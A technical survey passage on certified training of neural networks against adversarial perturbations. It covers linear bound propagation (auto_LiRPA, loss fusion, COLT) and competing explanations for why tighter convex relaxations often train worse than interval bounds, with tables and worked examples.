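Until 2020, researchers who wanted linear bounds for a new architecture had to derive and program them by hand. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated this with a software library, auto_LiRPA. LiRPA stands for linear relaxation based perturbation analysis, the paper's name for the family of methods that includes CROWN and the dual network.

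The library represents a network as a computation graph, in which each node is an operation and the arrows show which results it uses. Each type of operation needs one rule that bounds its output by linear functions of its inputs. Back-substitution applies these rules node by node, from the output to the inputs. This resembles automatic differentiation, but it propagates coefficients of bounds instead of derivatives.

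A node may feed several others, as in residual networks, so the algorithm processes all the nodes that use a given result and adds up their coefficients before going further back. For example, the output ReLU(x) − x with x in [−1, 1] has a true range of [0, 1]. The ReLU's upper line, (x + 1)/2, contributes a coefficient of ½, and the direct connection contributes −1. These sum to −½, so the upper bound is ½ − x/2, which is at most 1. Bounding the two terms separately would give 1 + 1 = 2.

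The nonlinear operations still need bounds on their inputs, which the library can compute by linear methods or interval arithmetic. Xu and colleagues recommend interval arithmetic for training, which extends the CROWN-IBP bound to any graph.

The perturbations can also apply to words or weights instead of pixels. For text, Xu and colleagues allowed up to six words of a sentence to change to listed synonyms. The linear bound is a sum of one contribution per word, and dynamic programming finds its extreme value under the limit on substitutions. For each word in turn, it compares keeping the word with using one of the remaining substitutions on its worst synonym. Xu and colleagues also perturbed the weights to train small networks whose loss provably changes little when the weights move slightly.

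### Loss fusion

CROWN-IBP carries one row backwards for every class, so its computation and memory grow with the number of classes. That is manageable for the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but not for the thousand of ImageNet. Xu and colleagues removed this growth with loss fusion, which treats the loss as the output node of the graph. Cross-entropy is ln S, with

S = 1 + Σ exp(zᵢ − zₜ), summed over the wrong classes i.

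S is a single number, so one row is enough to bound it. Each exponential is convex, so over a given range it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints. Adding these lines gives a linear upper bound on S, which the backward pass propagates to the input. This takes time proportional to that of an ordinary pass, regardless of the number of classes.

Fusing the loss can also tighten the bound. Suppose there are two wrong classes, whose logit differences are v and −v for some hidden value v between −1 and 1. Bounding each difference separately gives 1 for both and a loss of ln(1 + 2e) = 1.86, although v and −v can't both equal 1. With fusion, the straight lines that bound e^v and e^−v from above have opposite slopes, which cancel when the lines are added, and the bound equals the true maximum of ln(1 + e + 1/e) = 1.41.

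Xu and colleagues prove that fusion never loosens the bound on the loss if the fused and unfused versions use the same bounds on the logit differences. In practice, the fused version may have to base its linear bounds on looser interval bounds, whereas unfused CROWN-IBP bounds the differences with a backward pass. This may be why Kaulen and colleagues generally got better results on CIFAR-10 without fusion.

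The technique matters most with many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, unfused training ran out of memory on all four architectures tested. With fusion, an epoch took between 2.9 and 4.8 times as long as ordinary training. The table compares certified accuracy at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 1/255 on Tiny ImageNet:

| Network | CIFAR-10, intervals | CIFAR-10, fused | Tiny ImageNet, intervals | Tiny ImageNet, fused |
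|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 30.44% | 33.38% | 12.04% | 12.69% |
| DenseNet | 30.41% | 32.43% | 13.13% | 14.56% |
| WideResNet | 29.96% | 32.23% | 14.85% | 15.86% |
| ResNeXt | 29.59% | 31.75% | 12.30% | 13.05% |

The gains over interval bounds are consistent across architectures, at two to three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and about one on Tiny ImageNet. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255, the fused method certified 8.73% of test images, compared with 6.13% for Gowal and colleagues' method. The fused method's clean accuracy was only 16.23%.

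Xu and colleagues also trained two kinds of language network to judge the sentiment of film reviews. With six word substitutions allowed, the share of test sentences certified for a Transformer was 77.4% when it was trained with linear bounds and 76.6% with intervals, averaged over five runs. For an LSTM, an older recurrent design, the difference was 0.4 points, well within the variation between runs.

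### Attacking the relaxation layer by layer

In 2020, Balunović and Vechev of ETH Zurich introduced COLT (convex layerwise adversarial training). COLT uses an attack to search inside a tight relaxation for points that the network misclassifies, and trains the network to correct those errors instead of minimising the relaxation's bound.

Training proceeds in stages. In the first stage, the attack searches the perturbation set itself, as in ordinary adversarial training. At each later stage j, COLT

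1. freezes the first j layers, so that their weights no longer change,
2. encloses everything these layers can output for the perturbed image in a zonotope, using the DeepZ relaxation,
3. runs PGD inside the zonotope to find a point with a high loss,
4. trains the remaining layers to lower the loss at that point.

If the remaining layers classify every point in the zonotope correctly, the network is robust on that image. A misclassified point prevents this proof, even though it may not correspond to any permitted image. *Improving the Certified Robustness of Neural Networks via Consistency Regularization* (2020), which reuses the procedure, describes how gradients stop at the frozen layers. The optimiser therefore never has to differentiate a bound through the whole network.

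COLT adds a penalty to keep the next layer's relaxation small. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), the penalty sums −l·u, the area of a ReLU's DeepZ parallelogram, over the unstable ReLUs. COLT estimates l and u using random projections. The loss changes gradually from one stage to the next, so the attacked region does not change all at once.

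The penalty matters because the attack alone does not directly tighten the relaxation. *Adversarial Training and Provable Robustness* (2020) reports that when the region is loose, strong adversarial points are easy to find and lie far from its boundary. Correcting the network at such points does not necessarily shrink the region.

In figures collected by Lee and colleagues, COLT certified 60.5% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 78.4%. CROWN-IBP had certified 54.0%, with a clean accuracy of 71.5%. Some of COLT's lead comes from verification, because it used an exact verifier based on mixed-integer programming, while CROWN-IBP used its own bound. SRI Lab, ETH Zurich (2020), which released COLT's code, warns that certifying the whole test set can take several days. Kaulen and colleagues later obtained 60.94% for CROWN-IBP with better tuning and a complete verifier, which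 suggests that the training methods are closer than the original figures indicate.

COLT's success did not extend to larger radii. At 8/255, COLT certified 27.5%, compared with 33.1% for CROWN-IBP. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, it certified 85.7%, compared with 93.0%.

Balunović and Vechev conjectured that tight relaxations do worse in training because their complicated losses are hard to optimise. COLT's result at 2/255 supports this to some extent, since COLT uses the DeepZ relaxation but optimises differently. Its weaker results at larger radii show that changing the procedure was not enough there. The conjecture also leaves open which property of the loss causes the difficulty.

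## The first explanation: smoothness of the loss, 2021

At NeurIPS 2021, Lee and colleagues proposed that tight bounds are hard to train with because the resulting loss is not smooth. A loss is smooth if it and its gradient change little from one training step to the next, so the gradient stays accurate over the whole step. They argued that interval bounds give a smoother loss than linear bounds, and that smoothness matters more than tightness at large radii. Lee's doctoral thesis, *Robustness of deep neural networks to adversarial attack* (2021), gives the full proofs and further experiments.

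### Training curves at 8/255

Lee and colleagues trained the medium-sized network of Gowal and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a target radius of 8/255. They trained for 200 epochs, with 10 of ordinary training, 120 of ramping up the radius, and 70 at the full radius. They compared interval bounds, the CROWN-IBP bound without the shift to intervals, and CAP, the linear programming method of Wong and colleagues. The table also includes Lee and colleagues' own method, described below.

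| Bound | Training loss at the start | Certified accuracy, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.64 | 26.81% |
| CROWN-IBP | 1.20 | 24.18% |
| CAP | 0.85 | 26.09% |
| Lee and colleagues | 1.20 | 29.08% |

Early in the ramp-up, when ε was small, the tighter bounds gave lower losses, as expected. But by the end of training, interval training had a lower loss than CROWN-IBP or CAP. This reversal is more notable than the difference in certified accuracy between interval training and CAP, which is only 0.7 points.

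### Three measures of smoothness

To explain the reversal, Lee and colleagues tracked three quantities during the ramp-up, each at the value of ε then in use:

- Loss variation is how far the loss moves from its current value along the direction of the next training step. They evaluated it at ten points, up to five times the normal step length.
- Gradient difference is the distance between the gradients at two successive steps.
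- Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between those gradients. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 if they are perpendicular and 2 if they are opposite.

The loss ½hw², which has a single weight w and gradient hw, illustrates these measures. Training starts at w = 1 and takes one step with a learning rate of 0.1. If h = 1, the weight moves to 0.9 and the gradient changes from 1 to 0.9, so the gradient difference is 0.1 and the cosine distance is 0. If h = 15, the weight overshoots to −0.5 and the gradient changes from 15 to −7.5, so the gradient difference is 22.5 and the cosine distance is 2.

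The loss variation stayed small throughout interval training but was large for CAP and CROWN-IBP. Their gradients were also less stable, especially early in the ramp-up for CAP and in the middle of it for CROWN-IBP. When gradients change direction like this, momentum is less useful, because it averages past gradients, and training is more sensitive to the learning rate. Lee and colleagues held CAP's random vectors fixed when measuring its loss variation, because its random projections would otherwise have added noise.

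Lee also examined the loss along a curve joining the weights of an interval-trained network to those of a CROWN-IBP network, after adjusting the curve to keep that loss low. The CROWN-IBP loss still had a barrier, a point on the curve where it was higher than at either end, but the interval loss had none. This is consistent with the interval loss being easier to optimize, though the experiment covered only one pair of networks and one kind of curve.

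Unstable ReLUs seem to contribute to the roughness. During the ramp-up, their number grew under CROWN-IBP but stayed small under the other methods. Lee therefore added a penalty on unstable ReLUs to CROWN-IBP training. A large penalty weight reduced the number of unstable ReLUs, the loss variation and the gradient difference. Certified accuracy, however, was 24.00%, no better than without the penalty, so a smoother loss was not enough by itself. Lee notes that these networks did not reach a tight bound, and that a strong penalty can reduce a network's capacity.

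### How slopes affect the gradient

The theory concerns the linear bound p·x + q that back-substitution gives for each logit difference, where x is the image. Lee and colleagues call the slope vector p the relaxed gradient approximation, because it plays the role of the gradient of the logit difference with respect to x. Both p and q depend on the network's weights. Interval bounds can be treated as linear bounds whose lines are all flat, which makes p zero and q the entire bound.

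One theorem relates smoothness to the progress of training. Let L_ε be the certified loss at the target radius, θ the current weights and θ′ the weights after one step. During the ramp-up, the step follows the gradient at the current, smaller radius. Then

L_ε(θ′) ≤ L_ε(θ)·(1 − μ·cos²φ / (2‖Hu‖)).

Here φ is the angle between the gradients at the current and target radii, u is the unit vector along the current gradient, and H contains second derivatives of the target loss. The number μ is positive and at most half the squared length of the target gradient divided by the target loss. The factor ‖Hu‖ measures how quickly the target gradient changes along the step, so a smaller value guarantees more progress. The theorem assumes that the loss curves upwards along the step and that the learning rate is close to its ideal value, which in Lee's proof means between about 0.29 and 1.71 times that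 value.

Another theorem limits how much the gradient can change. Let D be the matrix of derivatives of p with respect to the weights, and D′ the same matrix after the step. The change in the gradient of the certified loss is at most the average over images of the largest value, over the classes, of

2ε‖D‖ + M‖D′ − D‖ + C‖θ′ − θ‖.

M is the largest norm of any image in the perturbation set. The three terms arise as follows:

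1. The worst image for the linear bound can change when the weights do. Each pixel moves by at most 2ε, from one end of its range to the other, and D determines how much this changes the gradient.
2. The derivatives of the slope vector can themselves change, and the gradient multiplies that change by the pixel values.
3. The constant q and the class probabilities computed from the bounds also change. The theorem assumes that the gradient of q and these probabilities change at most in proportion to the distance the weights move. C collects the corresponding constants.

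For interval bounds, p is always zero, so the first two terms disappear. Lee and colleagues conclude that the gradient of the interval loss changes less than the gradients of the losses from linear bounds, which agrees with their measurements. But the theorem gives only upper limits, so a larger limit for linear bounds does not prove that their gradients change more.

### Choosing the lower slopes

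This analysis suggested keeping the linear bounds but making p change less. In a network with one hidden layer, the norm of the derivative of p with respect to the output weights is at most the norm of the first weight matrix times the sum of the norms of the lower-slope and upper-slope vectors. The upper slope of an unstable ReLU already has its best value, but the lower slope can be chosen freely, so setting more lower slopes to 0 should give a smoother loss.

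Lee and colleagues tested this by varying how CROWN-IBP picks its lower slopes, while keeping interval bounds for the hidden layers. CROWN's own rule depends on whether −l is larger than u, and some variants drew the slope at random in one of these two cases. The loss tended to become smoother as more slopes were 0. Lee gives the following accuracies:

| Lower slope of an unstable ReLU | Clean | Under PGD | Certified |
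|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 29.34% | 26.16% | 22.40% |
| 0 if −l > u, otherwise 1 with probability ¼ | 35.50% | 27.33% | 25.53% |
| 0 if −l > u, otherwise 1 with probability ½ | 37.28% | 28.58% | 25.08% |
| CROWN's rule | 36.76% | 28.30% | 24.28% |
| 1 with probability ½ if −l > u, otherwise 1 | 29.31% | 23.32% | 21.62% |
| Always 1 | 28.59% | 22.97% | 21.27% |
| DeepZ's slope, u/(u − l) | 39.64% | 30.54% | 25.71% |
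| One gradient step | 42.86% | 33.12% | 28.55% |

Three variants with looser but smoother bounds than CROWN-IBP beat it by about a point. Two of them sometimes replace a slope of 1 with 0, and the third uses DeepZ's slope. This supports the smoothness explanation, though the gaps are small.

The variant with all slopes at 0 had a smooth loss but certified only 22.40%, which Lee and colleagues attribute to its loose bound. That explanation is incomplete, because interval training certified 26.81% in the experiment above, and its bound is never tighter than the variant's. With lower slopes of 0, CROWN-IBP's lines stay within the interval at every unstable ReLU, and it treats stable ReLUs exactly. Unless the interval loss is smoother, some other property must explain the difference. One candidate is that the variant's bound can jump when l reaches 0 and the lower line switches from y ≥ 0 to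 y = x.

### One gradient step

Their own method chooses the lower slopes by their effect on the loss. At each training step, it

1. draws a random starting slope between 0 and 1 for every unstable ReLU,
2. computes the derivative of the certified loss with respect to each slope,
3. moves each slope by at least 1 in the direction that lowers the loss, and cuts the result off at 0 or 1.

The update uses only the sign of the derivative and moves each slope with a nonzero derivative by at least the length of the permitted range, so each of these slopes ends at exactly 0 or 1. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss computed with the updated slopes.

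Most slopes tend to end at 0. Lower lines affect an upper bound only where a ReLU has a negative weight. For example, a network might output −ReLU(h), with h between −1 and 2. With the lower line y ≥ αh, the output is at most −αh, which is largest at h = −1, where it equals α. Any increase in α loosens this bound, so the step sets α to 0, which gives the true maximum, 0. CROWN's rule picks slope 1, because u is larger than −l, and gives a bound of 1. More generally, the worst case for a single ReLU tends to lie near its lower limit l, where a steeper lower line gives a worse bound.

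A slope of 0 is not always best, and one step can overshoot. In the earlier example, ½ReLU(h + 1) − ReLU(h) with h between −1 and 1, the bound is ½ + |½ − α|. Starting at α = 0.3 gives a bound of 0.7, but the step moves α to 1 and raises the bound to 1. Such cases seem to matter little in practice. Lee compared one step with seven smaller ones. One step gave certified accuracies of 50.38% at 2/255 and 29.44% at 8/255, and seven gave 50.80% and 28.47%.

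On the same trained network, the slopes from one step gave tighter bounds on average than CROWN's rule, DeepZ's slope or random slopes. The method also produced fewer nonzero slopes during the ramp-up than CROWN-IBP did, and its loss was about as smooth as that of interval training. Because it improved both tightness and smoothness, it is hard to tell how much each contributed. An epoch took 116 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 52 for CROWN-IBP, 15 for intervals and 751 for CAP, which had to use smaller batches to fit in memory.

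### How the result depends on the radius

Lee and colleagues then trained networks with all four methods at a range of radii. The CIFAR-10 results below are for the shallower of their two networks, the one shown in the training curves, but after 400 epochs. They certified each network with the bound used to train it.

| Dataset | ε | Intervals | CROWN-IBP | CAP | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
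| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.48% | 97.90% | 96.81% | 97.64% |
| MNIST | 0.2 | 93.69% | 92.03% | 88.94% | 95.66% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 89.55% | 83.72% | 52.15% | 90.21% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 82.04% | 76.20% | – | 84.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 44.61% | 49.85% | 51.50% | 50.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 37.20% | 35.53% | 38.12% | 38.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 6/255 | 31.21% | 28.96% | 30.97% | 33.10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 29.05% | 24.63% | 26.98% | 30.30% |
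| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 21.74% | 15.58% | 17.93% | 22.13% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 56.17% | 60.12% | 62.91% | 60.56% |

The paradox of certified training thus depends on the perturbation radius. On CIFAR-10, CAP beats intervals by almost seven points at 2/255 and by 0.9 points at 4/255, but intervals are 0.2 points ahead at 6/255. CROWN-IBP falls behind intervals at a smaller radius, between 2/255 and 4/255. On MNIST, both CAP and CROWN-IBP beat intervals at ε = 0.1 but do worse than intervals at 0.2.

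Accuracy under PGD helps show which of these gaps reflect the networks and which may come from the certificates. At 8/255, the CAP and interval networks both classify 33.2% of images correctly under attack. The interval network's certified accuracy is two points higher, but a complete verifier might remove that lead. At 6/255, the CAP network is three points more accurate under attack, so the true crossover may lie at a larger radius than the table suggests. At 16/255, training on the tighter bound did produce a less robust network, because the CAP network's accuracy under PGD is only 19.33%, below the interval network's certified accuracy. The same is true on MNIST at ε = 0.3, where the CAP network's accuracy under PGD is 64.16%.

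The size of the gap on MNIST also depends on the training radius. For a test radius of 0.3, Lee and colleagues trained CAP at 0.3 and the other methods at 0.4. They report that with a training radius of 0.3 and no clean loss, intervals certified 87.10% and CROWN-IBP 85.03%, a gap of about two points instead of six. They could not train CAP at 0.4, and they used a slightly smaller network for it on MNIST.

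Jovanović and colleagues found the same dependence in their own MNIST experiments and noted that the paradox rarely appears at small radii. On a fully connected network, training with DeepZ beat training with intervals by 3.0 points at ε = 0.1 and 2.7 points at 0.2, but lost by 9.8 points at 0.3. On a convolutional network, DeepZ led by only 0.3 points at 0.1 and was 2.5 points behind at 0.2. The radius at which intervals overtake a tighter bound therefore depends on the architecture as well as the dataset and the bound.

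Lee and colleagues attribute the pattern to the ramp-up, which relies on weights that are robust at a small ε being a good starting point for a larger one. A tight bound gives a low loss at small ε, but if the loss is rough, training may not move far enough to find weights suited to large ε. They think the network overfits to small perturbations, and that this may cause the weight shrinkage Zhang and colleagues observed. They also attribute the success of the CROWN-IBP schedule to its gradual shift to the smoother interval loss.

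The one-step method's results partly support this account. It is close to the best method at small radii and the best of the four at nearly all the larger ones. On the deeper CIFAR-10 network it certified 52.11% at 2/255 and 31.56% at 8/255, though the CROWN-IBP schedule's published result at 8/255 is 1.5 points higher. More successful methods since then combine bounds with adversarial attacks, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

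### Where the theory fails

Jovanović and colleagues object that the theorem on gradients does not cover most of the bounds it is meant to explain. The theorem assumes that the class probabilities change at most in proportion to the change in the weights. But the hBox, CROWN and CROWN-IBP bounds can jump after an arbitrarily small change in the weights, which makes the probabilities computed from them jump too. The theorem therefore does not apply to CROWN-IBP, one of the two linear bounds in the training curves, though this objection does not affect CAP, whose bound is continuous.

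The treatment of interval bounds has a problem as well. Because p is zero for intervals, the theorem puts the whole interval bound into q and then assumes that the gradient of q changes gradually. Consider a hidden neuron ReLU(wx + 1), where x lies within ε of x₀ and w is close to 0, so that the ReLU is always on. Interval and linear bounds give the same upper limit,

wx₀ + ε|w| + 1.

As w passes through 0, the derivative of this limit jumps from x₀ − ε to x₀ + ε. For the linear bound, p = w and the term 2ε‖D‖ accounts for the jump. For the interval bound, q jumps, which violates the assumption. The two losses are equally rough here, yet the theorem seems to favour intervals. The theorem's assumptions may still hold between two nearby sets of weights with no such kink between them, but the theorem does not show that kinks are rarer for interval bounds.

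The measurements do not depend on the theorem. In the setting Lee and colleagues tested, interval training had a more stable loss and gradient than CAP and CROWN-IBP. But a jump in the bound would also raise the measured loss variation and could change the gradient abruptly, so the measurements alone are not enough to distinguish roughness from discontinuity. The comparison with CAP is more informative because CAP's bound has no jumps, yet its loss was still rough. Balauca and colleagues later treated non-smoothness as a separate obstacle to training, alongside discontinuity and sensitivity.

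## The second explanation: continuity and sensitivity of the bounds, 2021–2022

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Defenses*, attributed the paradox to two other properties of a bound, its continuity and its sensitivity. A bound is continuous if it changes without jumps as the weights change. Its sensitivity is the degree of the formula that describes how it changes with the first-layer weights. Each of the four common relaxations tighter than intervals is either discontinuous or highly sensitive, and Jovanović and colleagues argue that gradient descent works poorly with such bounds. *Certified Defenses* was an early version of *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, which was published in final form in 2022.

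### The best achievable certified accuracy

Their argument starts with the theorem that a strictly tighter relaxation cannot do worse, given the best weights for each. Fix an architecture, a set of images and a radius ε, and let C(θ, R) be the certified accuracy of the network with weights θ when relaxation R does the certifying. Suppose that relaxation T is strictly tighter than relaxation S, so that T certifies every image S certifies, whatever the weights. Let θ_S be the weights with the highest certified accuracy under S, and θ_T those with the highest under T. Then

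C(θ_S, S) ≤ C(θ_S, T) ≤ C(θ_T, T).

The first inequality holds because T is tighter, and the second because θ_T is the best choice for T. Best weights always exist because certified accuracy on a finite set of images can take only finitely many values. For any fixed weights, a tighter relaxation also never gives a higher certified loss, because it never gives a higher bound on a logit difference. The lowest loss it can reach is therefore no higher either.

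The theorem applies to hBox and intervals. In the forward version of hBox, an affine neuron with weights wⱼ gives the shared error k a coefficient of size |Σⱼ wⱼEⱼₖ|, where Eⱼₖ is the coefficient of that error in the incoming neuron j. Interval arithmetic on the same incoming ranges adds the absolute values, giving Σⱼ |wⱼ||Eⱼₖ|, which is at least as large. A ReLU turns a given input range into the same output range under both methods. The hBox ranges start out equal to the intervals and therefore never become wider.

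So when hBox training certifies fewer images than interval training, as it did on MNIST at ε = 0.3, better weights exist that it did not find. Gradient descent may have stopped at a poor point, or the weights with the lowest training loss may not be the ones that certify the most test images. The theorem does not identify the cause, and Jovanović and colleagues concentrate on gradient descent.

The theorem gives no guarantee for DeepZ, CROWN or the CROWN-IBP bound, since none of them is strictly tighter than intervals, but it does apply to some close variants. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* proves that CROWN with suitable lines is tighter than intervals, and using y ≥ 0 as the lower line of every unstable ReLU is enough for that proof. The same choice makes the CROWN-IBP bound strictly tighter than intervals. Lee and colleagues trained this variant, with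 all lower slopes at 0, so its poor result on CIFAR-10 was also a failure to find better weights.

Other work suggests that tighter relaxations can have an advantage in principle. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) studies which functions a ReLU network can compute so that a given relaxation analyses them exactly. For convex piecewise-linear functions of one variable, CROWN and the triangle relaxation can be exact, but intervals in general cannot. An example is |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) with x in [−1, 1]. Intervals give an upper bound of 2, while CROWN's upper lines, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to the true maximum of 1. Intervals can also be exact for monotonic functions of one variable.

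How much this limitation matters in practice is unclear. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof by Baader and colleagues that networks certified with intervals are universal approximators, so a large enough network can approximately overcome it.

### The jump in CROWN's bound

A network with a single adjustable weight w is enough to make CROWN's bound jump:

y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1.

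The ReLU's input lies between l = w − 1 and u = w + 1, so the ReLU is unstable for w between −1 and 1. In that range the smallest possible output is 1, because x = −1 sets the ReLU to 0.

For w below 0, −l is larger than u, so CROWN uses the lower line y ≥ 0 for the ReLU. Its lower bound on the output is then 1, which is exact. For w above 0, CROWN uses y ≥ x + w, whose minimum is w − 1, and adding 1 gives a lower bound of w. As w passes 0, the bound drops from 1 to 0, although the true minimum stays at 1. DeepZ uses a lower line with slope (1 + w)/2, which gives the lower bound (1 + w²)/2.

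| w | True minimum | Intervals | CROWN | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.625 |
| −0.01 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The CROWN-IBP bound also jumps, because CROWN-IBP applies CROWN's rule in its pass back from the output. On this network the two bounds are identical.

*Why Tighter Convex Relaxations Harm Certified Training* (Jovanović, 2022) shows the same switch on a ReLU with l = −5 and u = 8. When u falls below 5, the lower line changes from y ≥ x to y ≥ 0, and the lowest output that CROWN allows jumps from −5 to 0.

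In the first layer, l and u are equally far from the neuron's value on the clean image. So −l = u exactly when that value is 0, and CROWN's rule switches whenever training turns a first-layer neuron on or off for the clean image. The switch changes the lower bound on the neuron's output by u, which is half the width of its input range and proportional to ε. If x varied only between −0.1 and 0.1 in the example, the bound would drop from 1 to 0.9. Larger radii therefore cause larger jumps, which fits the finding that tight bounds do worst at large radii.

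### The jump in hBox's bound

hBox has no jump on this network, but it has one when the output is the difference between two identical neurons:

y = ReLU(x + w) − ReLU(x + w), again with x between −1 and 1.

The output is always 0. While the ReLUs are unstable, hBox replaces each with the interval [0, w + 1] and ignores that both depend on the same x. Its lower bound on the difference is therefore −1 − w, which approaches −2 as w approaches 1. At w = 1 both ReLUs become stable, so hBox represents each exactly as x + w, the two cancel, and the bound jumps to 0.

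| w | Intervals | hBox | CROWN | DeepZ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.375 |
| 0.99 | −1.99 | −1.99 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 1 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each neuron's individual range is close to [0, 2] on both sides of w = 1. The bound jumps because hBox starts to track the relation between the neurons' values. Interval analysis never tracks this relation, so its bound stays at −2.

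Both examples need only one or two hidden neurons. In a larger network, any unstable ReLU can cause a jump when −l = u under CROWN, and any ReLU can cause a jump when l = 0 under hBox. Back-substitution adds up the effects of these jumps at the output.

### Why interval and DeepZ bounds never jump

Interval bounds are continuous because each layer computes them with continuous operations, and any chain of continuous operations is continuous. An affine layer computes each new l and u by multiplying the old ones by weights and adding, and a ReLU layer takes the maximum of each with 0.

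DeepZ requires more care because back-substitution involves choices. Jovanović and colleagues check each point at which a choice can change:

1. A neuron's weight in the running sum passes through 0. Back-substitution then swaps the neuron's upper line for its lower line, or the reverse. At that moment the line is multiplied by 0, so the swap makes no difference.
2. l reaches 0, and an unstable ReLU becomes stable and on. Both lines approach y = x, the rule for the stable case, for the same reason as in zSmooth, the DiffAI rule with the same slope λ = u/(u − l).
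3. u reaches 0, and an unstable ReLU becomes stable and off. Both lines approach y = 0, again as in zSmooth.

λ has no limit as l and u both approach 0. But the neuron's range then shrinks to the point 0, so any slope between 0 and 1 gives the same bound.

CROWN also passes these three checks. Its discontinuity comes from a fourth choice, between two lower lines that differ at the point where CROWN switches between them. hBox passes the first and third checks but fails the second, because its lines for an unstable ReLU approach y ≥ 0 and y ≤ u instead of y = x.

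A tight relaxation can give a bound without jumps. *Certified Defenses* also proves that the bound is continuous when it comes from the triangle relaxation's linear program, the tightest relaxation that treats each ReLU separately. The program's constraints change continuously with the weights, and the proof uses duality to show that its optimum does too.

### Deriving the sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues use sensitivity to explain why DeepZ trains poorly at large radii, which continuity does not explain. They move all the first-layer weights by δ along the gradient, keep everything else fixed, and write every neuron's bounds l and u as functions of δ. Each bound is a ratio of two polynomials, and the sensitivity is the highest degree of these polynomials at the output.

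Consider a network with five layers, counting the ReLU layers separately, and 100 neurons in each layer. The first layer is affine, so its bounds have degree 1 under every relaxation, as long as no weight changes sign. The degree of the later layers' bounds depends on the relaxation.

For intervals, a ReLU either keeps a bound or replaces it with 0, and an affine layer adds multiples of the incoming bounds. Neither operation raises the degree of a polynomial, so the degree remains 1 up to the output. The same is true of hBox, whose ReLU rules contain only x, 0 and u.

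For DeepZ, the slope λ = u/(u − l) puts δ in a denominator:

- Layer 2 (ReLU). Both parts of λ have degree 1. Multiplying λ by the input x, which also has degree 1, gives degree 2.
- Layer 3 (affine). The layer adds 100 fractions, and putting them over a common denominator multiplies their denominators together. For example, 1/(2 + δ) + 1/(3 + δ) becomes (5 + 2δ)/((2 + δ)(3 + δ)), which has degree 2 although each part has degree 1. A sum of 100 fractions of degree 2 has degree at most 200.
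- Layer 4 (ReLU). Here u and l are themselves fractions of degree 200, so their quotient λ can have degree 400. Multiplying by x brings this to 600.
- Layer 5 (affine). The sum of 100 such fractions has degree at most 60,000.

CROWN uses the same upper lines, so it reaches the same degree, even though its lower lines have constant slopes.

The CROWN-IBP bound differs at layer 4. Its l and u come from interval arithmetic and have degree 1 in every layer, so λ has degree at most 1. The ReLU raises the degree only from 200 to 201, and the final affine layer raises it to 20,100. The table gives the highest possible degree after each layer.

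| Layer | Intervals and hBox | CROWN-IBP | DeepZ and CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, affine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2, ReLU | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3, affine | 1 | 200 | 200 |
| 4, ReLU | 1 | 201 | 600 |
| 5, affine | 1 | 20,100 | 60,000 |

If each layer has M neurons and B pairs of ReLU and affine layers follow the third layer, the degree is 2·3ᴮ·Mᴮ⁺¹ for DeepZ and CROWN, and 2Mᴮ⁺¹ + Mᴮ + … + M for CROWN-IBP. The five-layer network has B = 1, and adding one more pair raises the degree to 18 million for DeepZ and CROWN and to about 2 million for CROWN-IBP.

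### How jumps and high degree mislead gradient descent

The gradient describes the loss only very close to the current weights, so near a jump it gives no information about the loss on the other side.

Balauca and colleagues illustrate this with ReLU(x + w) + 1, treating CROWN's lower bound as a loss to be minimised. Suppose training starts at w = 0.25 with a learning rate of 0.1. The bound initially equals w, so its gradient is 1 and the first two steps lower both w and the loss to 0.15 and then 0.05. The next step takes w to −0.05, where the loss jumps to 1. The bound is constant for negative w, so the gradient is 0 and training stops at four times the initial loss. Averaging the loss over random changes to the weights, as they later do, removes the jump.

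With hBox, the gradient can point away from a jump that would improve the bound. In the example with two identical neurons, the lower bound is −1 − w for w between −1 and 1, so gradient descent raises it by reducing w until both neurons are off at w = −1 and the bound is 0. The bound is also 0 from w = 1 onwards, where both neurons are on and can still carry information about the input, but the gradient between −1 and 1 does not reflect this.

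A loss that is a fraction of degree N can have up to 2N − 2 turning points, so one of degree 1 has none. Balauca and colleagues therefore interpret sensitivity as the number of local minima, where gradient descent may get stuck.

Even DeepZ's degree-2 bound for ReLU(x + w) + 1 has a misleading shape. The true minimum is 1 for every w up to 1, but the bound dips to ½ at w = 0. Training to raise the bound therefore increases w if it starts at 0.1 and decreases it if it starts at −0.1. Only increasing w can take it above 1, where the true minimum begins to rise.

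Interval bounds don't solve this problem either. They are exact here and therefore flat for every w below 1, so training on them would not change w. CROWN has a jump, but it gives a useful gradient from any starting point between 0 and 1. Continuity and a low degree therefore do not guarantee that a loss works well for training.

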